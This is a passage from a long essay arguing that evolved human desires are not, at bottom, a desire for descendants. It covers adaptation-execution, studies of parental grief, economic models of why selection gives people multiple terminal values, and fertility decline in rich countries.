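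Tooby and Cosmides were criticising a school of researchers who explained behaviour by how well it serves fitness in present conditions. The primatologist Robin Dunbar, for instance, had written in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species could come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides call this approach the "adaptiveness program", a name they take from the anthropologist Donald Symons, who had made similar objections to it. They argue that it gets the order of causes wrong. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in, so those conditions can't have shaped its adaptations. The organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", and its behaviour will suit present conditions only as far as they resemble the past.

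Their main example is the kibbutz, a communal settlement in Israel. Kibbutzim raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy, and these children grew up with little sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to the Westermarck effect, in which close contact in the first years of life dampens later attraction. Among hunter-gatherers, children who grew up in such close contact were often siblings. Inbreeding can give a child two copies of a harmful gene, so a disposition to find one's childhood companions unattractive would have raised fitness. In a kibbutz, the same disposition rules out suitable partners.

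A researcher who assumed that people pursue fitness would look for some hidden advantage in this avoidance. To show how easy it is to invent one, Tooby and Cosmides propose that strangers may make better mates because they are easier to deceive than someone who has known you since infancy. They say that one can always construct such an account, if necessary by adding details about the situation. But the Westermarck effect explains the avoidance whether or not it benefits anyone.

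The example also counts against the motive claim. Young people in a kibbutz presumably knew who their siblings were. If they had wanted descendants above all, and had avoided each other only so that their children would be healthy, knowing that they weren't siblings should have removed their reason to do so. Instead, their lack of attraction seems to have depended on whether they had shared a nursery.

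Yudkowsky later restated the view in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title uses Tooby and Cosmides's terms. An adaptation-executer is an organism that acts on traits that raised its ancestors' fitness, without itself pursuing fitness. Yudkowsky compares these traits to a screwdriver. A designer made it to turn screws, but a murderer might use it as a weapon and a child might use it as a chisel. The designer's purpose helps explain why the screwdriver exists and has its shape, but only the shape is in the screwdriver itself, so a cross-headed screwdriver won't change to fit a slotted screw. Likewise, a history of ancestors who ate well explains why people have taste buds, but a person inherits only a sensor connected to the brain's machinery for learning.

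Yudkowsky thinks that people don't work out what would have been best for their ancestors. He therefore considers it close but still wrong to say that people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. Those societies had no chocolate, for example, so a person eating it today has no ancestral answer to follow.

One reader objected that the slogan sets up a false choice. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, yet everyone would agree that it was trying to win. Similarly, an organism could maximise its expected fitness by executing its adaptations, and would fail in a strange environment only because its expectations were out of date.

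A system can execute a program and pursue a goal at the same time, so the slogan can't settle the matter by itself. Deep Blue's program calculated how good each position was and chose moves by looking ahead to positions that scored well. That is why we can say it was trying to win, and not just that it often won. A moth that flies into a lamp makes no comparable calculation about descendants. People do look ahead and compare outcomes, so whether their calculations are about descendants is a question of fact.

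### Grief for children of different ages

One attempt to get evidence on this question concerns parents' grief. A child's death is among the worst things that can happen to a parent's fitness, but the size of the loss depends on the child's age. Biologists measure it by reproductive value, the number of children that someone of a given age can still expect to have. Leaving aside a correction for population growth, the reproductive value of a person aged x is

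v(x) = Σ s(x, y) × m(y)

where s(x, y) is the chance that someone now aged x survives to age y, m(y) is the average number of children people have at age y, and the sum runs over all ages from x onwards.

Suppose that in some hunter-gatherer group a newborn girl has a 60% chance of reaching 15, and that women who reach 15 have four children on average. The newborn's reproductive value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A ten-year-old girl has survived the most dangerous years. If her chance of reaching 15 is 96%, her value is 0.96 × 4 = 3.84. Her value falls after she starts having children, because only future children count, and it reaches zero when she can have no more. In a rich country where 99% of newborn girls reach 15 and women have 1.7 children on average, a newborn's value is about 1.68 and a ten-year-old's about 1.70. These figures are invented, but they show why reproductive value climbs steeply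 through childhood only where many children die.

*Human Grief* (Crawford, Salter and Jang, 1989) compared curves of this kind with judgements by adults in Canada of how intensely parents would grieve for sons and daughters who died at different ages. According to one reader of the paper, participants imagined two sons or two daughters dying in a car accident and said which death would cause the parent more grief. The ages ran from one day to 50 years. The researchers turned the answers into a scale using the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's method for such comparisons. Two deaths get the same score if people split evenly between them, and the more lopsided the vote, the further apart the scores. In the simplest version of the method, a vote of 84% to 16% puts them about one unit apart.

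The judgements followed reproductive value more closely than age, and they followed the reproductive values of women among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, more closely than those of people in British Columbia. The correlations are usually given as 0.92 for the !Kung and 0.64 for the Canadians, where 1 is a perfect match. Yudkowsky gives both figures in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, along with a summary of the study from Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal* (1994). According to Wright, expected grief rose until just before adolescence and then began to fall.

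Yudkowsky concludes that parental grief "is not even subconsciously about reproductive value". If it were, he argues, it would have adjusted to Canadian conditions. Selection favoured parents whose feelings rose and fell with a child's prospects in conditions like those of the !Kung, and their descendants in Canada have inherited those feelings even though they live in different conditions. On this account, grief tracks ancestral reproductive value, but nobody has to represent reproductive value to feel it.

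The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky cites it along with a sample of 221 people, but it was calculated across only ten ages. Two smooth curves that both rise in childhood and fall in adulthood will correlate strongly over ten points, whatever the reason for their shape. Perhaps parents become more attached to a child over years of living together, then less dependent on the relationship as the child grows up. This would produce a similar rise and fall without any fine-tuning by selection. The !Kung are also only one group, and their way of life in the twentieth century may not have been typical of earlier hunter-gatherers.

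Another limitation is that the participants only imagined grief. *When a Child Dies* (Littlefield and Rushton, 1986) had already collected ratings of the intensity of grief from 263 bereaved parents. Yudkowsky defends the use of imagined grief by arguing that the prospect of losing a child is what makes a parent careful while the child is still alive. This is reasonable for parents of living children, but participants who were not parents may have been reporting which deaths their society considers saddest.

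Most of these doubts are about whether selection tuned grief so precisely, and they do little to defend the view that parents secretly want descendants. If that view were right, a Canadian parent should expect to grieve about as much for a newborn as for a ten-year-old, because the two have almost the same reproductive prospects. If people expect to grieve much more for the ten-year-old, that is hard to explain by a secret desire for descendants and easier to explain by the years that parent and child have lived together.

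The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had drawn too strong a conclusion. The study may show that parents don't respond intelligently to reproductive value, but it doesn't follow that they care about their children purely for the children's own sake. Hanson is right, because a father's affection might depend on how healthy a child is, or how much the child resembles him, without his noticing. But a feeling can depend on something without being a desire for it. For example, people sleep worse in hot weather, but they don't sleep in order to be cool.

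### An unconscious desire for descendants

A defender of the motive claim can still say that the desire for descendants is real but hidden. People can have motives they don't recognise. A man may believe he gives to charity out of kindness, then notice that he gives much less when nobody will find out. Some have also suggested that people who deceive themselves about their selfish motives are better at deceiving others, in which case selection could have favoured keeping those motives unconscious.

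This suggestion fits the desire for descendants rather badly. People have reason to hide a motive if others would think less of them for having it, but parents are generally open about wanting grandchildren, and many bring it up often. If selection had favored hiding this desire thoroughly behind a love of children for their own sake, it would be odd for people to express it so freely.

An argument that the desire would be hidden if it existed is not evidence that it exists. A defender would need to find parents who care less about a child when they lose hope of descendants, for example on learning that the child is infertile and has no siblings to help. Yudkowsky has written that he would be very disturbed to learn that parents didn't grieve for a child they believed to be sterile. Some treatments for childhood cancer leave the patient infertile, and parents who have been told this generally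 still care whether the treatment works.

One response is that the unconscious does calculate reproductive value, but gets it wrong. A commenter on the grief study suggested that Canadians "miscalculate" by using mathematics more suitable for the !Kung. Taken literally, this would mean that a Canadian mother who knows that nearly all babies survive also unconsciously believes that a large proportion of them die, and that no evidence can change this belief. The simpler explanation is that attachment builds up over years of living together and loosens as the child grows up. This would produce a similar rise and fall in grief, and nothing in the results favours the hidden-belief explanation over this one.

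Another objection concerns the line Yudkowsky draws between selection's history and a person's motives. One reader of his post *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary* doubted that anyone could define this line precisely, since human beings are not ideal optimisers. Another had noticed, when trying to put his reasons into words, that he kept thinking about status and what other people would think of him. In some cases, probably nobody can say whether a person is pursuing status or just has a disposition that makes certain things attractive. But these cases don't help the motive claim much, because it needs every other human desire to lie clearly on one side of the line, as a means people adopt in the service of descendants, and so it can't be true if the line doesn't exist.

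### Could selected function fix what a desire is about?

A more philosophical way to rescue the argument, without relying on hidden calculations, is to ask what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that this depends on the state's function, which in turn depends on the history of selection behind it.

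A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves past it, including a pellet flicked by an experimenter. Millikan says that the brain state that sets off the snap means something more like "food" than "small dark moving thing", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. So a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, even though its nerves are working perfectly. On this view, a desire is about whatever it has the function of bringing about. Someone might then argue that every desire selection has given us has the function of bringing about reproduction, so all of them are about reproduction, whatever people find when they look inward.

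Someone who holds that evolved desires aim at reproduction would have to show that the content of a desire is the last of the effects for which selection favoured it, rather than an earlier one. Thirst made people drink, drinking kept them alive, and staying alive allowed them to have children. If the last effect fixed the content, thirst and hunger would both be desires to have children. We could then no longer explain why a thirsty man goes to the tap and a hungry one to the fridge, and explaining such differences is one of the main reasons for talking about desires. The heart also contributes to reproduction, but its particular function is to pump blood. Any theory that bases content on function must identify what each desire does in particular. Thirst gets people to drink, so on such a theory it is a desire for water.

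Millikan's own theory also allows people to have desires whose contents they did not inherit. She holds that a mechanism whose function is to produce new states in response to circumstances can give those states new functions. A woman who has seen a picture of Venice can therefore have a desire to go to Venice, although none of her distant ancestors benefited from wanting to go there.

Even if a parent's wish for a son's happiness were somehow about descendants, as the extreme version holds, that would not establish the sceptic's motive claim. The wish would not have to depend on a belief that the son's happiness will produce descendants, so it could still survive the broken-link test. The sceptic would have redescribed what the parent wants without finding any further end for which the parent wants it.

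## Why selection would make people care about things besides offspring

A person who wanted only descendants could treat eating, courtship and nursing a sick child as means to that end. Selection could therefore have given people a single terminal value and left them to use their intelligence to work out how to achieve it. The economists Rayo and Robson (2012) ask in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* why this did not happen. They see little doubt that people value food and many other things for their own sake, although biologically these are only means of producing offspring.

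The motive claim is appealing partly because of the idea that selection, which favors only reproduction, would not produce people with any other goal. Economists have found several reasons why it would, all of which depend on what a person can and cannot find out in one lifetime.

### Selection as designer, person as agent

Economists often study cases in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows more. The owner of a firm, for example, sees the year's profits but not how hard the manager works, so the owner writes a contract that pays the manager more when profits rise. In 1994, the game theorist Ken Binmore described evolution in the same way, with selection as the principal and the person as the agent. The person knows about local conditions, such as where the deer are this week. Unlike an owner, selection can change what the agent wants, but it cannot tell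 the agent anything.

Selection can't know or choose anything, so Rayo and Robson are using a metaphor when they write that nature "knows" that food is good for people. They mean that food has been good for people for so long that those who liked it left more surviving children than those who didn't. The economists skip the long process of trial and error and ask which desires a designer would choose. This shortcut can mislead, because selection works by small changes to what already exists and may never reach the best design.

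### Too few births to learn from

Suppose a woman cared only about having surviving children, and had to find out which of two foods was better for them. She could feed some of her children one and some the other, and compare the results. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that nobody has enough children to make such a comparison reliable.

Suppose half of the children who eat one food survive, and 55% of those who eat another. If a mother has ten children and gives each food to five of them, the better food will produce more survivors only about 44% of the time. The worse food will produce more 32% of the time, and the rest will be ties. If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, she will choose the better food about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than if she had tossed a coin at the start.

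A statistician can work out how many children she would need. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of finding the difference if it is real. If the survival rates are p and q, the number of children needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two standards. With rates of 0.5 and 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. The woman would need more than 3,000 children altogether. A less demanding standard would reduce the number, but not to anything that one family could supply.

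Selection does not have this problem, because its results accumulate over many families and generations. Suppose some people inherit a liking for the better food and others a liking for the worse, so the first group averages 10% more surviving children. If we ignore chance and the complications of sexual inheritance, a liking that starts in 1% of the population will reach half of it in about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, even if nobody knows anything about survival rates.

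Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a simpler example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. Some individuals are experimenters, who try each option once and then stick with whichever produced more, choosing at random if the results tie. An experimenter has a 4/9 chance of getting two offspring from A and one from B, and a 4/9 chance of a tie, so it settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and on B, the worse option, with probability 1/3. Another type prefers A from birth. These individuals average 5/3 offspring each, whereas experimenters average 14/9 once they have made their choice. At these rates, the type that prefers A would double its numbers relative to the experimenters in about ten generations.

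An inborn preference for A is an advantage only while A remains the better option. If the options change from place to place or from year to year, learning helps too. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, combines inborn preferences with learning. In his model, a person chooses between two ways of getting food, each yielding varying amounts, like a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds. The person doesn't know the rate at which each amount consumed leads to offspring, but gets more utility from amounts with higher rates. They try the two options in turn, keep a running total of the difference in utility, and settle on one when its lead is large enough.

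Robson proves that this rule leads to the best possible result in offspring, whatever the odds on the two machines, as long as there are a great many plays. The person needs no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that any other rule that does as well for all possible odds must produce choices that fit the same utility function. Because the utility attaches to food, the person can learn from thousands of meals instead of a handful of births.

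Some animals seem to learn in roughly this way. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to find out more about the options, and came within 5% of the best possible total.

He also compares such a utility function to the scores Deep Blue gave to chess positions. Deep Blue used these scores because it could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. A programmer can set them by analysing many complete games to see how much each piece or feature of the board contributes to winning. Similarly, nobody can calculate how a particular meal will affect the number of their grandchildren, and a liking for food makes the calculation unnecessary.

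### The part of an act's value that people do not grasp

This explains why people should like food, but not how much they should like it, or why they don't have a separate inborn liking for everything useful. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that a desire for something needs to be only strong enough to make up for the part of that thing's contribution to fitness that people fail to take into account. If people like sex and know what leads to it, for example, they don't need another desire for courtship.

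In this model, a person has to decide whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. They will survive to reproduce with probability p if they eat it and probability q if they don't. They can't observe p or q directly, but they receive a signal about each and use a rule to turn each signal into an estimate. Crucially, the model assumes that they use the same rule however reliable the signal is, because selection cannot equip them with the right rule for every situation.

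The person assigns a utility of 1 to success, 0 to failure, and y to the act of eating. If δ is the amount by which they think that eating improves their chances, they will eat when

y + δ > 0

If y, a person's liking for eating itself, is 0, they eat only as a means to success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best for fitness only if eating and not eating are equally good, on average, in the cases where they seem equally good to the person. If eating is better in those cases, selection favours a positive y.

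In one of their examples, the person knows p, their chance of success if they eat, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Their chance if they don't eat is always 1/3, but they don't know this, and their estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two options seem equally good to them, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best value of y is 1/3. A person who eats only as a means succeeds half of the time, while a person who also likes eating succeeds about 52.5% of the time. Liking food only partly makes up for the missing knowledge, since someone who knew that the chance without food was 1/3 would succeed about 55.6% of the time without liking food at all.

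Samuelson and Swinkels think that selection can shape people's tastes much more easily than it can supply inborn knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever group does better, however complicated the effects of carrots on the body are. Building a brain that already knows about vitamin A and all its effects would take far more trial and error. People do seem to have some inborn knowledge of grammar, but a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and would probably still be less useful than people's tastes.

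The model also predicts stronger urges where people's own judgement is less informative. For example, people can resist blinking for only a few seconds before the urge becomes too strong. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that stopping would be a good idea.

They explain temptation in a similar way. A hunter who thinks today's hunt is too dangerous is probably right, because he has recent experience of the terrain and the animals. He is more likely to be wrong if he thinks food is so plentiful that he can leave the steak in front of him, because a famine can follow many good years. Selection would therefore favour a stronger pull towards food that is already there than towards food he still has to catch. This may be why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. A woman on a diet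 can be sure the nuts will do her no good and still want them, as we should expect if selection favoured the desire because it could outweigh people's beliefs.

### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson combine these ideas in a more general model. In it, a person's fitness depends on what they do and on the state of the world. Some facts about the world have stayed the same long enough to shape people's desires, while others are local and each person has to discover them. If people knew both kinds of facts, a desire for offspring alone would lead them to the best choice. At the other extreme, selection could attach a utility of 1 to the best action in every possible circumstance and 0 to every other action, which would turn people into automata.

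Rayo and Robson reject both possibilities as descriptions of people. They cite evidence that potential mates with compatible immune systems smell good, although nobody is born with any knowledge of immune systems. People are not automata either, since they draw conclusions from what they observe and change their plans. In the case that remains, the person has only local information, and their utility function cannot change in response to it. With some further assumptions about how actions and circumstances affect fitness, Rayo and Robson prove that the person will still make the best choice if their utility function has the form

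U = offspring + α

where α depends on the actions themselves. They also prove that offspring alone would almost never be enough.

It is easiest to see how α works in a case with one action. Suppose that a person has to decide how much of a certain food to eat, and that their fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount. Their own experience suggests that the ideal is 4 units, the experience of their ancestors suggests 10, and both are equally reliable. The best choice is then 7. But someone who wanted only offspring would eat 4, since they have only their own experience to go on. Now give this person an additional desire to eat close to 10 units, which is just as strong. Leaving out a constant, they will maximise

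−(x − 4)² − (x − 10)²

and so they will eat 7 units. If the ancestral information were nine times as reliable as their own, the additional desire would need nine times the weight, and they would eat 9.4 units.

Rayo and Robson illustrate the point with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. Hikers hardly ever have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an inherited fear of bears will seldom mislead them. They have many good reasons to cross a river, and whether a crossing is safe depends on the river and the weather, so it makes sense for their own judgement to count for more. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson reject the common view that the strength of a preference matches how much its object contributes to fitness.

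Another person's behaviour can also provide information. If a neighbour spends all day gathering nuts, she may know something about this year's crop. Rayo and Robson show that selection can favour a utility function that makes people want to do more of something when others do more of it, and they offer this as a sketch of how a concern with status might evolve. The sketch is incomplete because the person in their worked example wants to match the neighbour, which is different from wanting to be admired or to rank above others.

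Offspring still appear in the formula for U, but with adjustments that are not means to having descendants. Rayo and Robson point out that the person would give up expected offspring for more food. A defender of the motive claim might still say that the formula includes a desire for descendants, but Rayo and Robson also note that the same utility function can be divided up in more than one way. Since the number of offspring depends on actions and circumstances, we could describe the person's desires in those terms without mentioning offspring. The model therefore leaves open whether people want offspring at all, but it gives us a reason to expect that they want other things, provided that selection has come reasonably close to the best design.

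### Wanting the child's welfare or wanting the pleasure

Robson thinks of utility as pleasure, though Robson and Robalino are more tentative about this interpretation. If he is right, selection may have made food, sex and children pleasant, and people may want only the pleasure. This would not support the motive claim, since a desire for pleasure is not a desire for descendants. But it would mean that parents value a child's welfare only as a means to pleasure.

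Sober and Wilson argued against this in *Unto Others* (1998) by comparing two ways to build a parent who will reliably look after a child. One parent wants the child to do well for the child's own sake, so she acts when she believes the child is in danger. The other wants only to feel pleasure and avoid pain. She acts only if she also feels bad about the danger and believes that helping is the best way to feel better. Either of these extra steps can fail. She may be too tired to feel much, or she may realize that a drink would calm her with less effort. If, for illustration, each extra step works 95% of the time, she will fail to act in about one in ten of the emergencies in which the other parent would help.

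Sober and Wilson also thought that a parent with both kinds of motive would be more reliable than one with only the selfish kind, because one motive could work when the other failed. A direct concern for the child's welfare should not have been much harder to evolve, because an animal that can want that welfare as a means can already think about it, and wanting it as an end would not take noticeably more energy. They concluded that people probably have both kinds of motive.

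The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that this depends on how the parent's mind links the child's safety to the parent's own relief. If the link is an ordinary belief, evidence or clever reasoning could break it. But minds also store some information in ways that are much harder to change. For example, a visitor to a tower with a glass floor may know that the glass will hold and still be unable to step onto it. If selection could make the link between helping and relief that firm, the pleasure-seeking parent might protect the child as reliably as the loving one. Stich concluded that the evolutionary argument does not settle whether people are ever truly altruistic.

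I conclude only that Sober and Wilson describe one design that works well, and that Stich describes another that might work equally well. A pleasure-seeking mother with an unshakeable belief that only helping will relieve her would be very hard to tell apart from a loving one. She would refuse the drink, and like the sympathetic students in Batson's experiment, she would offer to take Elaine's shocks even when she could easily leave.

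A defender of the motive claim could borrow Stich's idea and say that people want only descendants, but are unshakeably convinced that food, friendship and a child's welfare will lead to descendants. Such a mind would need as much built-in guidance as one that simply wanted these things, plus a desire for descendants. Selection may have produced minds like this, but good design gives us no reason to expect that it did.

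### Criticisms of Robson's method

An argument that a design would have been useful does not show that it evolved for that reason. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever faced a problem like the one with the two slot machines. The solution also requires remembering a running total over a long period, which Vromen doubts even modern people could do without mistakes. He thinks ancestors with more limited minds would more likely have repeated a choice that had just satisfied them and switched after one that hadn't. An animal that followed this rule might keep switching forever, even with the right utility function.

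If so, Robson has explained why intelligence is useful once you have preferences, but not why preferences evolved. This is awkward for him, because he thinks that preferences came before advanced reasoning.

Vromen also objects to Robson's decision to pit his reasoning creatures against automata whose genes dictate every choice. Robson argues that automata would require too many resources as the number of options grew. With 100 foods, an automaton would need an instruction for each of the 4,950 possible pairs, whereas a creature with a utility function would need only 100 utilities and the ability to compare them. Vromen sees no reason why an automaton should work through pairs, and no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with automata.

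He thinks Robson has ignored the more likely possibility that people have many specialised mental mechanisms. Each responds to a particular kind of situation, such as finding a mate or detecting a cheat, and guides both what people learn and what they want. Specialised mechanisms can be faster than general reasoning and make fewer mistakes in familiar situations, though they may do badly in new ones.

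Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may be correct, and his criticisms weaken Robson's account of how preferences evolved more than they weaken the case against a single desire for descendants. The small-sample problem would affect any creature that tried to learn from its own births, so it does not depend on slot machines or automata. If specialised mechanisms do guide people's behaviour, it may be harder to separate their beliefs from their desires, and so their instrumental values from their terminal ones. But people with mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats would not obviously need an overall desire for descendants.

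### Whether intelligence should favour a desire for descendants

A defender of the motive claim might welcome Samuelson and Swinkels's result that a person who fully understood causes and probabilities would do strictly better by wanting only descendants than by also wanting food and sex. Similarly, in Rayo and Robson's example, the additional desire loses weight as people's own information becomes more reliable. Human beings are unusually intelligent, so perhaps selection has been moving them towards a single desire for descendants.

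But even a brilliant hunter-gatherer would have lacked information, because she would have had only a few children to learn from. She could have learned more by pooling observations with other people, but to detect the difference between 50% and 55% survival, they would have had to track what thousands of children ate and which of them survived. Good records of this kind go back only a few centuries, which is a short time for selection, even if the advantage were as large as 10%.

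A mutation that produced a desire for descendants would have appeared in people who already got hungry, enjoyed sex and loved their children, so it would have helped only where these motives led to choices that were bad for reproduction. A mutation that replaced hunger with a desire for grandchildren would have been dangerous in anyone who didn't understand nutrition. Keeping the old desires and getting better at satisfying them may have been safer, so selection could favour greater intelligence without changing what people ultimately wanted.

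Selection could still have produced a desire for children or grandchildren as one desire among several. Many people clearly have such a desire, and it would fit easily into Rayo and Robson's formula.

### Terminal values with an evolutionary explanation

Rayo and Robson call the things people value terminally "primary" and the things they value instrumentally "secondary". Their best example of something secondary is money. In their account, food is primary because of its effects on reproduction, but people need not think about reproduction when they eat, just as a child who likes biscuits need not.

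In the models, selection favours a direct desire over an instrumental one because people lack the beliefs that the instrumental one would need, or because their beliefs are too unreliable to act on. If our ancestors had been able to see how every meal and every hour of childcare would affect later generations, they might have managed with a single terminal value and treated everything else as a means. A value that served reproduction can therefore still be terminal, and our ancestors' ignorance of its effects may be the reason.

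A parent's concern for a child could have evolved this way. No parent can work out how many descendants they will gain by comforting a child after a nightmare, and parents who simply cared about the child would have done better than parents who tried to calculate. Such concern need not disappear when a parent learns that a gay son is unlikely to have children, but the models do not guarantee that it will last. Rayo and Robson assume for simplicity that people's utility functions do not respond to local information, though they recognise that real desires sometimes do. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day. A parent's affection could in principle respond to a child's reproductive prospects, and we have to look at how parents behave to find out whether it does.

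## Whether people's choices maximise their descendants

People who want food, company and their children's happiness as ends in themselves might still make the choices that leave the most descendants. The behaviour claim is that they do, much as the warbler flew south when its fitness required it. Rich countries are a good place to test the claim, because most people there have enough food, money and medicine to raise many more children than they do.

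### What a fitness-maximiser would do

Having as many babies as possible would not maximise a person's descendants. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would fail in the real world. One reason is that childbearing is hard on parents. Penn and Smith (2006), in *Differential fitness costs of reproduction between the sexes*, found that among 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895, parents survived less well the more children they had and the faster they had them. Mothers' survival suffered more than fathers'. Another reason is that children compete with each other for food and care. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, which uses three generations of Finnish church records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how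 well those children did.

A maximiser would therefore go on having children until another one would reduce the number of descendants in the long run. A couple with two children who have three each will have six grandchildren. A couple with six children will have more than that unless their children average one child or fewer. So a small family would be the better choice only if children from large families had far fewer children themselves.

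People's choices may maximise their descendants where food is scarce. But hardly any child starves in a rich country, so if people's choices maximised their descendants there too, families would be large, and people with more money would have larger ones.

### Fewer children in richer countries

Demographers usually measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. In 2024, the United Nations estimated the world figure at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below the replacement level of about 2.1. South Korea's official figure for 2024 was 0.75. If that rate continued, 100 South Koreans would have about 38 children and 14 grandchildren between them.

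In most of Europe, the number of children per mother began falling from more than five to fewer than three in the late nineteenth century, while living standards were rising. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, doubts that any theory of human fertility faces a bigger challenge than explaining such declines. Differences within countries are also hard to reconcile with the claim that people's choices maximise their descendants. Liu and Lummaa (2013) recount that Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of human behaviour in 1986 by observing that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children.

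Falling child mortality explains part of the decline in births. A couple who want three grown children need five births if 40% of children die, but only three if none do. However, a couple maximising their descendants would take advantage of better survival to have more grown children, rather than stopping at three.

Contraception makes small families easier to achieve, but it can't fully explain them, because fertility fell in France at the start of the nineteenth century and across much of Europe between 1880 and 1920, long before the pill. Contraception doesn't always reduce fitness, since a woman who spaces her births may keep more of her children alive. But so many people use it to stop at one or two children that it is hard to argue that people's behaviour maximises their descendants.

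Others have no children at all. Some of them wanted children, but in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2024, 57% of Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely ever to have children said a major reason was that they just didn't want to. A childless woman can still help relatives, but if she would otherwise have had two children, her help must give her siblings more than four extra children to satisfy Hamilton's rule. Very few aunts can help that much in countries where most people have two children or fewer.

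Adopting an unrelated child is even harder to reconcile with the claim. The child's relatedness to the adoptive parents is zero, so the benefit weighted by relatedness is zero however much the child gains. Many adoptive parents can't have children of their own and so give up less than other people would, but a maximiser in their position would spend the time and money on nieces and nephews. Care for stepchildren is weaker evidence against the claim. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (1999), who studied men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, note that men do look after children their partners had with other men, but doing so may improve a man's chances of having children with the mother.

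Sperm donation lets men have descendants with very little effort. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. Clinics in several countries pay donors and still have to advertise for them, whereas they could charge donors if men generally maximised their fitness. A volunteer can't count on hundreds of children, because clinics turn many applicants away and some countries limit the use of each donor. But even Britain's limit of ten families would give a man far more children than most men have.

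These cases show that people don't always maximise their fitness. The weaker claim that they come close on average could still be true despite a few unusual donors and some childless couples. It could even be consistent with the fall in fertility if small families eventually left more descendants than large ones.

### Do small families pay off later?

*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes how having fewer children might lead to more descendants. In a modern economy, children no longer help produce the family's food, and they need years of education before they can earn a good living. Parents with fewer children can spend more on each. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that this could be the best strategy if the children's economic advantages eventually led to more descendants.

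The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested whether men in Albuquerque who had a moderate number of children ended up with more grandchildren than men who had many. Between July 1990 and July 1993, they carried out 7,107 short interviews with what they call a representative sample of the city's men, and longer interviews with 1,325 of them (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues 2002, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*). Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that the men with the most children, more than 12, had the most grandchildren, yet the most common number of children was two. Children from large families tended to earn less, but this didn't lead them to have fewer children themselves.

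There can't have been many fathers of 13, and the comparison stops at grandchildren, though the advantages of a small family might take longer to show. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had better data for testing this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They thought the Albuquerque sample might be biased, and used official records instead of interviews.

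Their study began with 14,192 births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They excluded babies they couldn't trace and people who had emigrated permanently before age 60, which left 13,672 people. For each person, they knew the parents' social position and number of children, and they used national registers to find the person's descendants up to the end of 2009.

Children from small families did better at school and earned more. Cohort members whose parents had seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, than those whose parents had one or two. They were also less likely to go to university. Most of these differences persisted among the parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren, though they were weaker. The educational benefit of a small family was greatest when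 the parents had high status.

None of this produced more descendants. To measure long-run success, Goodman and colleagues could not simply count everyone alive in 2009, because families that have children young fit more generations into the same period. They estimated each cohort member's fitness as

F = Σ r × v

where the sum runs over all living descendants, r is a descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and v is the descendant's reproductive value, as in the study of grief. A woman with four grandchildren who can each expect one more child gets 4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1 from them, and her own children add nothing if they are too old to have more.

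Estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with family size, without levelling off even among the largest families. If a moderate number of children were best, it would have risen and then fallen. The numbers of grandchildren and great-grandchildren followed the same pattern. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, or 2.3 if they had any, so most chose to have far fewer than would have maximised their fitness. Growing up in a large family didn't reduce a person's fitness either. Cohort members from families of seven or more scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher than those from families of one or two.

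Sons of high-status parents had more children than sons of low-status parents, mainly because fewer of them were childless. But this advantage did not continue in the next generation.

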